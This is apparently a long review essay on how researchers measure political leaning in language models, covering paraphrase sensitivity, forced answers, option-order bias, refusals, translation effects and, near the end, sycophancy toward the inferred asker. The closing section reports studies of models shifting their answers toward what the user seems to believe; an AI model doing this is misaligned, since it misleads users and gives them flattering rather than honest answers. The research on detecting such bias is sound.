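A stable overall score can also combine inconsistent views. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with legislators, judges and American voters, and found that the models' small overall partisan preference resulted from extreme views on particular topics that offset each other.

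### No leaning, or noise around one

Lunardi, La Barbera and Roitero argued in 2024 that when a model's answers change with the wording, the cause may be a lack of conceptual understanding rather than political bias. As Alali and colleagues summarize the argument, consistent answers across paraphrases may indicate a real leaning, but the approach doesn't measure how large it is. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) also call a model biased only if its answers are reliable across wordings.

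The alternative is that the model has a leaning and the wording adds noise, which can be reduced by averaging over many wordings. The results from Röttger and colleagues fall between these two views. Their models gave the same answer to some statements however they were asked, but their answers to others looked more like draws from a range of opinions.

Pure guessing can't explain how often the models answered consistently. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would stay on the same side across all ten lead-ins for one statement in 512, or about 0.1 of the 62 statements tested. Mistral was consistent on 48 and GPT-3.5 on 39. This doesn't prove that the consistent answers are political, because a model that always agrees would be consistent on all 62. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence on that point because they tested negated statements. Among clear answers, even their least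 reliable model failed to reverse its answer in only about a quarter of cases. A model that ignored the "not" would fail nearly every time, and one that guessed would fail half the time.

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) collected 156,240 responses to the PCT from six open models. Their 420 prompts combined 21 descriptions of a person whose perspective the model should take with 20 instructions, half multiple-choice and half open-ended, so the prompts differed in more than wording. The models' multiple-choice and written answers matched much better when they took a left-wing perspective than when they took others. When Llama 3 answered as a far-right person, the two disagreed 90% of the time. Wright and colleagues take this as support for a left-leaning default. It might equally come from safety training that makes models reluctant to write far-right text, which would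 be a real but narrower tendency.

They also searched the written answers for recurring justifications, which they call tropes, and found 584. On the statements about social values, 32 tropes appeared under every political perspective the models were assigned, including the argument that marijuana is less harmful than some legal substances. Because they separated supporting from opposing answers before looking for tropes, a shared trope means that the models at least sometimes took the same side for the same reason across perspectives, as would be expected if a default view persisted under the assigned role. But the tropes cover only about 20,600 of some 570,000 sentences, so they describe the most repetitive part of what the models wrote.

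An experiment could settle the matter by using about a hundred paraphrases of every statement, half of them negated and scored in reverse. The researcher would split the paraphrases at random into two sets and compare the results. If the model has no stance, the sets will disagree about which statements it supports, and the average score will be close to that of random answers. If it has a leaning with noise around it, the sets will agree, the average will stay on one side of zero, and statements whose answers flip between paraphrases will still fall on that side more often than not. If the sets agree but the average is near zero, the model has stable views on particular issues that don't add up to a lean.

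The results so far favour a political leaning with noise around it, at least for the few models that researchers have tested on the PCT in this way. The evidence from negated questions is the weakest. In Huang and colleagues' study, policy accounts for a high share of the variance, which shows that models respond to content but not that their responses add up to a left-wing score. Hartmann and colleagues' negated PCT does measure the score, but it was run only once, on an early version of ChatGPT.

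## Answer format: forced choices, option order and free text

The ten lead-ins produced usable scores because every prompt ended with a requirement to give an answer. Röttger and colleagues also ran the PCT without that requirement. They gave ten models all 62 statements, listed the four options and asked for an opinion. They counted an answer as valid if it picked exactly one option.

Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option for only about 76% of the statements.

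### What models do when they don't have to choose

Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers, ten from each of the ten models. In 95 of them the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. But only six refused to answer, while 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side, showing a lean that a scorer could have recorded.

Forcing a choice worked better on some models than on others. The team tried four prompt endings, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the asker would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included threats, and the two GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers with any ending.

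Röttger and colleagues argue that a forced answer is not the model's position. If a model takes no side by default, the side it picks when forced to choose is a poor basis for conclusions about its politics.

A forced answer may still show which way a model leans when it has to choose. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) offers some support for this, though it tested social bias rather than politics. Adding an option such as "Prefer not to answer" rarely shifted the results by more than five percentage points, and when models did choose a side, their answers closely matched their forced ones. But *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. For a model at the top of that range, any measured preference would come entirely from forcing a choice.

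I think the reply succeeds, but only for the narrower claim that the model leans left when it has to pick a side. That claim is useful to someone whose software needs a label from the model every time, but less so to someone who wants to know what a chatbot tells people who ask about tax.

### From four options to free text

Röttger and colleagues also removed the answer options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write, for example, a blog post giving an opinion on each statement. GPT-4 sorted the texts into agreement, disagreement and neither, and its labels matched those of human readers at least 99% of the time. The prompts asked for a "clear stance", so they still pushed the models to choose a side.

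GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched the other way on a single one. The paper describes the overall change as a move to the right on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions. Its percentages fit the following counts, which add up to the 19 and 23:

| Model | Economic switches to the right | Social switches towards libertarian |
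|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 6 | 11 of 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 of 10 | 9 of 13 |

At 0.37 points per switch, the economic scores would move right by about 0.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.5 for Mistral. Added to their multiple-choice scores, these shifts would leave both models left of zero. The estimate is rough because it ignores how strongly the models agreed or disagreed.

The change may have little to do with politics. According to Debevc and colleagues, agreement counts in one direction on 31 of the 43 social statements and in the other on 12, while the 18 economic statements split evenly. If a model simply became readier to disagree, about 72% of its social switches and about half of its economic ones would go the same way. For the two models combined, 20 of 26 social switches (77%) and 11 of 16 economic switches (69%) did. The economic figure is a little high, but chance alone would produce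 one at least that high about a tenth of the time.

Wright and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3, which agreed with many statements in multiple-choice form and disagreed more in free text. It also refused or stayed neutral more often in free text.

### Option order and labels

A model can also favour an option because of its position in the list or its letter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and measured how much more often than chance each model chose "A". All the models had a substantial bias, which was strongest in the small models and persisted when the option labelled "A" appeared elsewhere in the list.

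When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across them, whatever the question. Chatbot-style models varied more between questions, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the American public's than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions. This is less surprising given that the questions are about things like sex, income and health insurance, which a model doesn't have.

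The result matters more for the opinion surveys that Santurkar and colleagues used. On those surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models tend to look most like whichever groups have the most evenly spread answers. They suggest that the apparent shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans could be an artefact of ordering and labelling biases. This weakens what I called the best of the early designs, because comparing a model with real people doesn't help if the model is choosing options by their letters rather than their content.

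In a later study, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, and all nine favoured the last option in the list. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about a fifth of the scale's length.

Debevc and colleagues deal with both biases by using four arrangements of the options. With the letters A to D, they look like this:

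| Arrangement | First line | Last line | Choice of a model that always picks the first line | Choice of a model that always picks "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A: strongly disagree | D: strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Answers reversed | A: strongly agree | D: strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Letters reversed | D: strongly disagree | A: strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
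| Both reversed | D: strongly agree | A: strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

Each habit produces "strongly agree" twice and "strongly disagree" twice, so the average is zero on both axes. Reversing only the answers would also cancel both habits, but a researcher couldn't tell the two habits apart. The bias cancels only in the average. Each arrangement appears in about 75 of the 300 configurations, and any single configuration still contains the bias, which counts towards prompt sensitivity.

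Without this step the error can be large. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model which always chose the first option in the standard order, regardless of the statements' content, would score about (0, +4.36), well into the authoritarian half. The social score is high because 19 social statements have no counterpart pointing the other way, and at roughly 0.23 points each they add up to about 4.4. The economic score is about 0 because the economic statements cancel out.

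I doubt the sign of the +4.36 score, though. The first option in that order is "strongly disagree", and disagreement seems to be the libertarian answer to most of the social statements. In the free-text experiment, switches to disagreement were mostly in the libertarian direction. The "safety filter" introduction, which made models more willing to agree with some of the statements, moved social scores in the authoritarian direction. So +4.36 is probably the score of a model that strongly agrees with everything, and a model that strongly disagrees with everything would score about −4.36.

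If so, a model that always disagreed would get almost exactly the average social score of Rozado's 24 models, −4.19. Those models surely didn't disagree with everything, but we can't rule out from the score alone that a tendency to disagree contributed to it.

Rearranging the options doesn't remove a habit of choosing a particular answer, because "disagree" means the same wherever it appears. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models lean towards "no" whether that means agreeing or disagreeing with the content of the question. Two of Barmettler's models voted against 83–94% of Swiss referendum proposals, and opposed progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. Such habits cast more doubt on the "libertarian" half of the usual finding than on the "left" half, because the economic statements are balanced and the social ones aren't.

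### Scores near zero that don't mean centrism

The four arrangements have an awkward side effect. A model that follows letters or positions now averages (0, 0), just as random guessing does.

To tell such a model from a moderate one, Debevc and colleagues measure the share of the most probable answers that fall on the left or libertarian side, which they call directional agreement, and the share that fall at the "strongly" ends of the scale. For directional agreement on the social axis, they average the 31 statements and the 12 separately, so a model that agrees with everything, disagrees with everything or guesses gets 0.50.

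| Model | Directional agreement, economic | Directional agreement, social | "Strongly" answers, economic | "Strongly" answers, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to be a centrist | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The smallest Gemma model scores near the centre even though it takes strong positions almost four times out of five, because those positions point left and right equally often. When told to be a centrist, the 27B model instead mostly stays on the same side of each axis but gives milder answers, so its score moves towards zero for a reason related to what the statements say.

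A directional agreement of 0.50 can come from guessing or from firm views on both sides that cancel out. The better evidence that the 1B model was guessing is that it stayed at 0.50 when told to take each of five political roles. If it had understood the statements, its score should have moved at least a little when it was told to be a left-wing libertarian.

On the economic axis, directional agreement rises with size in both families, from 0.50 to 0.71 in Gemma and from 0.55 to 0.67 in Qwen. The simpler explanation for why larger models can look more left-wing on a chart of the scores alone is that the small ones hardly respond to the content. The balanced social figure of 0.70 shows that the 27B model's libertarian lean isn't just a habit of disagreeing.

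### Writing or reasoning before choosing

So far the models have mostly chosen an option straight away. Debevc and colleagues also ran an English version in which the model first answers in its own words. The software then adds a phrase such as "Final answer key:" and reads the probabilities of the four options. When both the written answer and the final choice were clear, they matched 95% of the time, though only 75% of the time for the smallest Gemma.

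Qwen 3 models can work through a question in a "thinking" mode before they answer. The researchers compared this mode with ordinary chat in 24 pairs, testing four models with no role and with each of five political roles. Thinking moved the economic score further left by an average of 0.33 points (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56). It moved the social score towards the libertarian end by an average of 0.20 points, but the interval included zero and one of the four models moved the other way.

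Thinking also made the scores less dependent on the prompt. The spread across configurations shrank on the social axis in all 24 pairs, to a median of 0.56 times its size in ordinary chat. On the economic axis it shrank in 16 pairs, to a median of 0.85 times. The position moved as well, so thinking did not just give a more precise measurement of the same position.

The 0.33 is an average over the political roles, so it doesn't measure the shift in the models' default lean. Each mode also ran with its own recommended temperature and length limit, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

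The comparison with direct answering is much weaker because only 12 configurations per model match exactly. Ordinary chat scored 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than direct answering, but both intervals included zero. Thinking mode scored 1.91 and 1.54 points further in the same directions. These gaps could matter more than most changes of wording, but 12 configurations are too few to rely on.

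Other studies don't show that reasoning removes format bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models to explain their reasoning before making economic choices. The estimated position bias grew in three of them, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and reversed direction in the fourth.

The effect of reasoning can also depend on how the software picks words. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with people's answers to the World Values Survey, using the average squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. When Mistral reasoned first, its distance from the American public was 0.022 if the software sampled its words at random, but 0.188 if the software always took the most probable word. For comparison, Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. Libovický recommends reasoning first and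 drawing dozens of samples. That seems sensible for studying what chatbot users see, since they usually get an explanation and not just a letter.

### Refusals and neutral answers

A researcher who doesn't force an answer has to decide how to treat missing answers. Suppose a model refuses ten of the 18 economic statements and answers the other eight "strongly", six on the left and two on the right. A strong answer to an average economic statement moves the score about 0.56 points left or right of the middle.

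| Treatment of the ten refusals | Economic score |
|---|---|
| Count each one as zero | −2.2 |
| Leave them out and scale up the other eight | −5.0 |
| Force strong answers, and all ten go left | −7.8 |
| Force strong answers, and all ten go right | +3.3 |

The eight answers alone don't settle even the side of the scale. Leaving the refusals out assumes that the model would have answered those statements in the same proportions as the rest. For an average over statements, the error from leaving them out is

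mean score of answered statements − mean score of all statements = Cov(a, s) / ā,

where a is the chance that the model answers a statement, s is the score it would get for answering and ā is the average of a. The error is zero only if the model's willingness to answer has nothing to do with which side it would take.

Refusals are spread unevenly across models and topics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports first-attempt refusal rates of 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 17.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Luna on prompts that included a biography of the user. The Llama models mostly refused on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare or gun control. Dropping their refusals would give the issues on which they rarely refused more weight in the average. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that abstention can also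 depend on the information in the prompt, so missing answers may differ between two versions of the same question.

Rozado repeated a question up to ten times until the model answered, which hides refusals. If a model declines nine times and then agrees, the data contain only the agreement.

Neutral answers need to be counted separately from refusals, because a refusal, unlike "it depends", doesn't state a position. Dropping neutral answers makes a model look more extreme than it is, since only the committed answers remain. Counting refusals as neutral can make a model that refuses political questions look centrist.

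In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) first model whether a language model answers at all, then separately estimate the political lean of the answers it does give. On 105 statements about American politics, GPT-3.5 avoided taking a side 92.55% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 55.02% of the time. Copies that the team had trained to be liberal or conservative avoided taking a side at most 12.56% of the time. Wachter and colleagues conclude that forced scales overstate bias.

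They are right that a compass score hides this avoidance, but a model that avoids taking sides isn't necessarily balanced. GPT-3.5's lean in the second stage is calculated from the about 7% of its responses that took a side, and the rest don't show which side it would favour. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* likewise warns against treating a high abstention rate as a sign that a model is unbiased.

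Refusals are sometimes a form of bias. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 154 times across two sets of prompts, mostly when the prompt concerned North Koreans. The standard procedure removed refusals before scoring, so none of its seven measures counted them.

A better practice is to publish the refusal rate and calculate the score with and without refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which uses matched pairs of prompts about international conflicts, reports each model's bias index for all pairs and again for only those in which neither answer refuses or rejects the premise. Full refusals ranged from none for Mistral Small 3.2 to 22.2% for Qwen3.5-122B. The Qwen model fully refused just one of the two prompts in 18% of pairs, and dropping those pairs would remove some of the clearest cases of unequal treatment.

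## Changing the language

Translating a questionnaire changes the language the model works in and also the meaning of the statements it judges, since no translation keeps every shade of meaning. A statement praising "liberal" policies, for example, would appeal to the left in American English but to the right in French, where "libéral" usually means in favour of free markets. If a model's score differs between English and French, the cause may be the model, the questionnaire or both.

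Survey researchers face the same problem when they compare countries. Their standard for a fair comparison is measurement invariance: people who hold the same position should be equally likely to give each answer, whichever version of the questionnaire they fill in. In symbols,

P(x | θ, l) = P(x | θ),

where x is an answer, θ the person's real position and l the language. If this fails, a gap between the French and British averages doesn't have to mean that the two publics disagree. With people, researchers can test for invariance by comparing many respondents in each language. A language model is more like a single respondent, and nobody has an independent measure of its θ, or even knows that it has one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore don't attempt the full statistical test. They ask the more practical question of whether a conclusion drawn in one language still holds in another.

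### Five models in three languages

They gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the PCT to five models. Each statement went to the model in a separate call, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and each model completed each version four times. The team then compared each model only with itself, statement by statement. These are the average scores, with the economic coordinate first:

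| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65, −3.87 | −3.53, −3.23 | −0.87, +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68, −5.28 | −5.75, −6.74 | −6.62, −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71, −6.09 | −5.81, −6.67 | −7.43, −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28, −6.03 | −6.28, −6.44 | −5.96, −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87, −5.35 | −6.59, −6.55 | −6.18, −7.39 |

Only one of the 30 coordinates is on the right or authoritarian side. The distances from zero are much less stable than the side. From English to French, GPT-3.5 moved 4.78 points to the right on the economic axis, while GPT-5.2 moved 1.72 points to the left. The item-resampling intervals, +1.94 to +7.94 and −3.13 to −0.50, both exclude zero. The changes are also large enough to reorder some of the models.

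The opposite directions are informative about the translation. Suppose a score is the sum of the model's usual position A, a translation effect T that is the same for every model, and a remainder D that is specific to the model in that language. The gap between French and English is then

C(m, FR) − C(m, EN) = [T(FR) − T(EN)] + [D(m, FR) − D(m, EN)].

The first bracket is identical for all five models, so it cancels when one model's gap is subtracted from another's. The gaps for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 differ by 6.5 points, and a French text that leans further right or left overall than the English one cannot explain any of that difference. Particular French phrases that the two models interpret differently still could.

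GPT-3.5 is the exception, and it also landed on the authoritarian right in the Bangla study mentioned earlier. A model that agreed more readily in French would move in much the same way, since a model that agrees with everything probably scores about (0, +4.36). The coordinates alone can't show whether that happened.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that no language moves all the models the same way. This is true of the full set, but without GPT-3.5, all four newer models were more libertarian on the social axis in Spanish and in French than in English, by 0.41 to 2.41 points.

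### Replacing the translation, the wording and the questionnaire

To test how much the official translations mattered, the team used DeepL, a machine-translation service, to retranslate the English statements into Spanish and French. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. With the official translations, 13 of the shifts between languages had an item-resampling interval that excluded zero, two of them only at the 90% level. With the new translations, 12 of the 13 shifts kept their direction and their intervals still excluded zero. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank from −1.72 to −1.19.

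The team also checked the official Spanish version for changes of meaning and found ten suspect statements. Leaving them out didn't reverse any of the Spanish shifts whose uncertainty intervals had excluded zero, so poor official translations are not the main cause.

The 12 out of 13 is a little less impressive than it looks, though, because both comparisons with English used the same English answers. If the English wording happens to give a model an unusual score, the same error appears in the official and the machine-translated results. A further test avoids this by rewording the English too. DeepL translated each version into German and back again, which altered 53 of the English statements, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French. These are the economic shifts relative to English in all three tests:

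| Model | French: official | French: new translation | French: reworded | Spanish: official | Spanish: new translation | Spanish: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.94 | −1.92 | −2.03 | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | +0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
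| Mistral Large | −1.31 | −1.75 | −1.53 | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

Across both axes, 11 of the original 13 shifts remained after the rewording. But GPT-3.5's rightward shift in Spanish disappeared, and Qwen-2.5, which had shown no clear shifts before, now showed three.

Much of this seems to come from the English scores. GPT-3.5's English-French and English-Spanish gaps both changed by about 2.2 points, as they would if only the English score had moved. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that rewording moved the English economic score to the right by 0.91 to 2.47 points in four of the models. They collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so they don't treat the difference as purely an effect of wording. Even so, for most models, translating the English questionnaire into German and back moved scores about as far as switching to Spanish or French did.

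The social pattern was more consistent. In all three tests, each of the four newer models was more libertarian in both Spanish and French than in English. Some of these differences are as small as 0.2 points, and the tests share some of their answers, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The team then switched to another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all scored further left economically in Spanish than in English, and GPT-3.5 no longer shifted to the right. Of the three models that moved left, only Mistral Large had also clearly done so on the official PCT. A finding such as "this model is further left in Spanish" therefore doesn't carry over from one questionnaire to the next, though both questionnaires show some difference between languages.

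### Fourteen languages and more

Because rewording had such large effects, it makes sense to average over many prompts before comparing languages. Debevc and colleagues did this for 14 languages and found that the standard deviation of the score across languages was often about 0.5 to 0.8 points. In the data from Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the standard deviation of a model's economic score across the three languages is between 0.2 and 1.0 for the newer models, and 2.4 for GPT-3.5. The two studies therefore roughly agree on the typical size of the effect. With a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8, one would expect the highest and lowest scores among 14 languages to differ by around two points, which isn't negligible.

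Debevc and colleagues describe this as drift and doubt that the models have a separate political map for each language. When they told a model to answer as, for example, a left-wing libertarian, in every language its score stayed closer to that region than to the opposite one. They found no simple divide between languages with a lot of training text and those with little, since Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French or German.

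Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the differences between languages. They gave the official PCT to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 lead-ins in each language. English tended to produce some of the most left-libertarian scores. On the social axis, this is the opposite of what Levy Yeyati and colleagues found for the newer models in their study. Scores in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were often closer to the centre or past it. In the smaller of two Aya models, the Turkish scores were firmly on the authoritarian right.

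The researchers also compared all 91 pairs of languages within each model. On the social axis, 28 pairs differed significantly in the smaller Aya model and 53 in the larger one. The researchers suggest that larger models develop more finely differentiated ideologies across languages. However, they also report that the larger Aya model's answers in nearly all the languages fell in a tight left-libertarian cluster, while the smaller model's were scattered across several quadrants. The larger model probably showed more significant differences despite this tighter cluster because it answered more consistently across lead-ins, which lets a statistical test detect smaller gaps.

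Unusable answers may explain part of the Persian result. The larger Aya model averaged 24.8 unusable answers in Persian, compared with 0.7 in English. The scoring formula starts at +0.38 on the economic axis and +2.41 on the social one, and the answers move the score from there. If unusable answers add nothing, a model that never gave a usable answer would score as mildly authoritarian. Unusable answers can't explain the Turkish scores, because the same model averaged only 1.3 of them in Turkish.

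*Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) is a still larger study, covering 15 models and 33 languages. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues' summary, changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as far from their centre as changing its assigned nationality did. Smaller models were more stable, but perhaps only because they tend to score near zero whatever the question. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe the translations as machine-made, which would mean that translation errors account for some of the spread, but Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), who reused the material in *Bias Beyond Borders*, call them human translations.

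Nadeem and colleagues report an average for each of 32 languages, with a 95% interval calculated by resampling the 62 statements. The average for English was −1.10, with an interval from −2.07 to −0.04. The highest average was +2.62, for Zulu. The intervals for eight languages, including English, were entirely below zero, six were entirely above it, and the other 18 included zero.

The accompanying text attributes these figures to DeepSeek alone, although the study also covers GPT-5, Claude and others. The 62 data points per language are consistent with this, since one model answering each statement once would produce that many. The figures also combine the economic and social axes, so they are not comparable with PCT coordinates.

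The positive scores need particular caution. Five of the six languages with positive scores are African (Amharic, Northern Sotho, Tsonga, Xhosa and Zulu) and the sixth is Thai. The scoring method gives agreement a positive value and disagreement a negative one, and its description doesn't make clear whether the researchers reversed the scores for statements on which agreement is the left-wing answer. If they didn't, the Zulu score of +2.62 may only mean that the model agreed more often in that language. The intervals also fit this explanation, because they imply a standard deviation between statements of about 2.3 in Tsonga and 4.1 in English. One might expect a smaller spread if the model barely knows a language and gives much the same answer to every statement.

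*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) gives more reason to think that models stay on the same side of the scale when the language changes. Most of the models it tested stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant across five Pakistani languages, though with more variation than in English.

### The case that language hardly matters

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found very little difference in models' political opinions across English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice applications. Because unreliable answers could be mistaken for differences between languages, they first tested 15 models for consistency across wordings and kept the six that passed at least half of the tests on average.

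Overall, results in none of the other four languages differed significantly from those in English. Models supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English, but such differences were few and much smaller than the differences between models. The models also failed to reproduce the differences between European publics seen in opinion surveys.

A model could have separate opinions in each language that happen to produce similar scores. To test this, Weeber and colleagues trained two of the models to be more left-wing or more right-wing, using only English statements from party manifestos. Answers in all five languages moved in the same direction by similar amounts, with a few small exceptions in Llama 3.1. If the opinions were separate, only the English answers should have changed.

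This is the strongest evidence that a model's political tendencies are shared between languages. Gurgurov and colleagues found something similar when they altered Llama 3.1's internal activations. They derived the direction of the change from English texts, but it also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. At one setting, though, the altered model gave an average of 33 unusable answers in Turkish.

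Neither experiment shows that a model has the same political leaning in each language before training. If a model scores −4 in English and −6 in French, and training moves both by +3, the gap is still two points. Weeber and colleagues' comparison of the untrained models addresses that question, but finding no significant differences is weaker evidence than showing that any differences are small.

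### Issues that divide countries

All of these studies measure positions on a left–right or libertarian–authoritarian scale. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) looked at disputes between countries instead. They chose 30 issues concerning the United States and 30 concerning China from some 13,000 news articles. They combined each issue with 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter or a report outline, in three framings and two languages, which made 36,000 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each response as supportive, neutral or critical.

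Subtracting the percentage of critical texts from the percentage of supportive ones gives these results:

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

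On the Chinese issues, neutral texts were the largest group in both languages. But for every model except Llama 3.3, including the American GPT-4o-mini, critical texts outnumbered supportive ones in English, and the reverse was true in Chinese. A small part of this shift comes from a general tendency to write more one-sidedly positive texts in Chinese, which also appears on the American issues, but the shift on the Chinese issues is far larger. Across all 60 issues, the prompt's language made slightly more difference than the model's country of origin.

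Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States. The effect against the United States is less clear from the totals, because the two American models became slightly more positive on the American issues when prompted in Chinese. Those issues also include topics such as a renewed summit between China, Japan and South Korea, where a supportive text isn't praise for the United States.

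### Why the results differ

GPT-3.5 allows the most direct comparison because it was tested in both the study that found the largest shift and the one that found almost none. Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured a difference of nearly five points between English and French. For GPT-3.5, Weeber and colleagues found significant differences between languages on some policy issues, but no comparable difference in the overall results. Both studies included English and French, so the choice of languages can't be the whole explanation. The studies may have used different versions of the model, but the more obvious difference is in their instruments.

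Weeber and colleagues recorded only whether the model agreed or disagreed, while the PCT also counts how strongly. Each move from "agree" to "strongly agree" is worth about 0.37 points, so five are enough to produce GPT-5.2's shift of 1.72, but they would not change a binary score. The PCT's economic coordinate also comes from just 18 statements. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' comparison of Spanish and English, five of them accounted for 57% of the total movement, counting shifts in both directions. With 239 statements, odd reactions to a few matter much less.

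Results also depend on which languages a study includes. Weeber and colleagues chose five Western European languages that all have plenty of training text, and they warn that their results may not extend to languages such as Chinese or Arabic. The studies that report scores on the other side of zero mostly include languages further from English, and their most extreme results come from small models. A weak model in an unfamiliar language may refuse, guess or agree with everything, and any of these can look like a change in political leaning.

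On the left–right scale, the evidence favours the view that a model has one political leaning that shifts somewhat between languages, at least for the major European languages and for models that respond to the content of the statements. Scores nearly always stay on the same side of zero, and English-only training shifts scores in the other languages in the same direction as in English. The size of the differences between languages depends so much on wording and questionnaire that it would be a mistake to read a French score as the model's "French politics". For languages with little training text, it's too early to tell whether a model has the same leaning, because existing scores don't separate political content from poor comprehension.

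Lim and Röttger's results don't fit the description of drift. When a model's texts about China are more often critical than supportive in English, and more often supportive than critical in Chinese, users in the two languages get texts that on average lean different ways on those issues. The PCT would not detect this, since it has no statements about Xi Jinping or Tibet. A model could give identical answers to all 62 PCT statements in both languages while its texts about China leaned differently in each.

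## Who the model thinks is asking

The language of a question is one clue to who is asking it. People often give chatbots stronger clues, such as their job, their religion or how they vote, and the model can adapt its answer. Researchers call this sycophancy when the answer moves towards what the user seems to believe or want to hear. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, attributes sycophancy to training with human feedback, in which raters tend to prefer agreeable answers and the model learns to give them.

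Survey researchers face a similar problem called interviewer effects, in which people answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. For example, Anderson, Silver and Abramson (1988) studied how an interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers to questions about race. A questionnaire given to a model has no visible interviewer, but the prompt may still suggest one. If it suggests a liberal, some of the usual left-leaning score could come from sycophancy.

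### The same questions from different askers

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first gave each model no description of the asker and had it answer the 62 PCT statements, 25 questions from the Pew Political Typology (a quiz that sorts Americans into political groups) and about 1,500 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. They knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered 1,540 of the survey questions.

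They then repeated the PCT, the typology and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, changing only what the prompt said about the asker. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another used the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" instead. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

To compare a model with each party's voters, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. For K options in order, it is

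W = Σ_k |F(k) − G(k)| / (K − 1), for k from 1 to K − 1,

where F(k) is the share of the model's answers that fall in the first k options and G(k) is the same share for the voters. The main runs recorded one answer per question, so W is just the average number of steps between the voters' answers and the model's, as a fraction of the longest possible distance.

Suppose that 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of Democrats choose the four options in turn, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of Republicans do:

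| Model's answer | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Second option | 0.25 | 0.40 |
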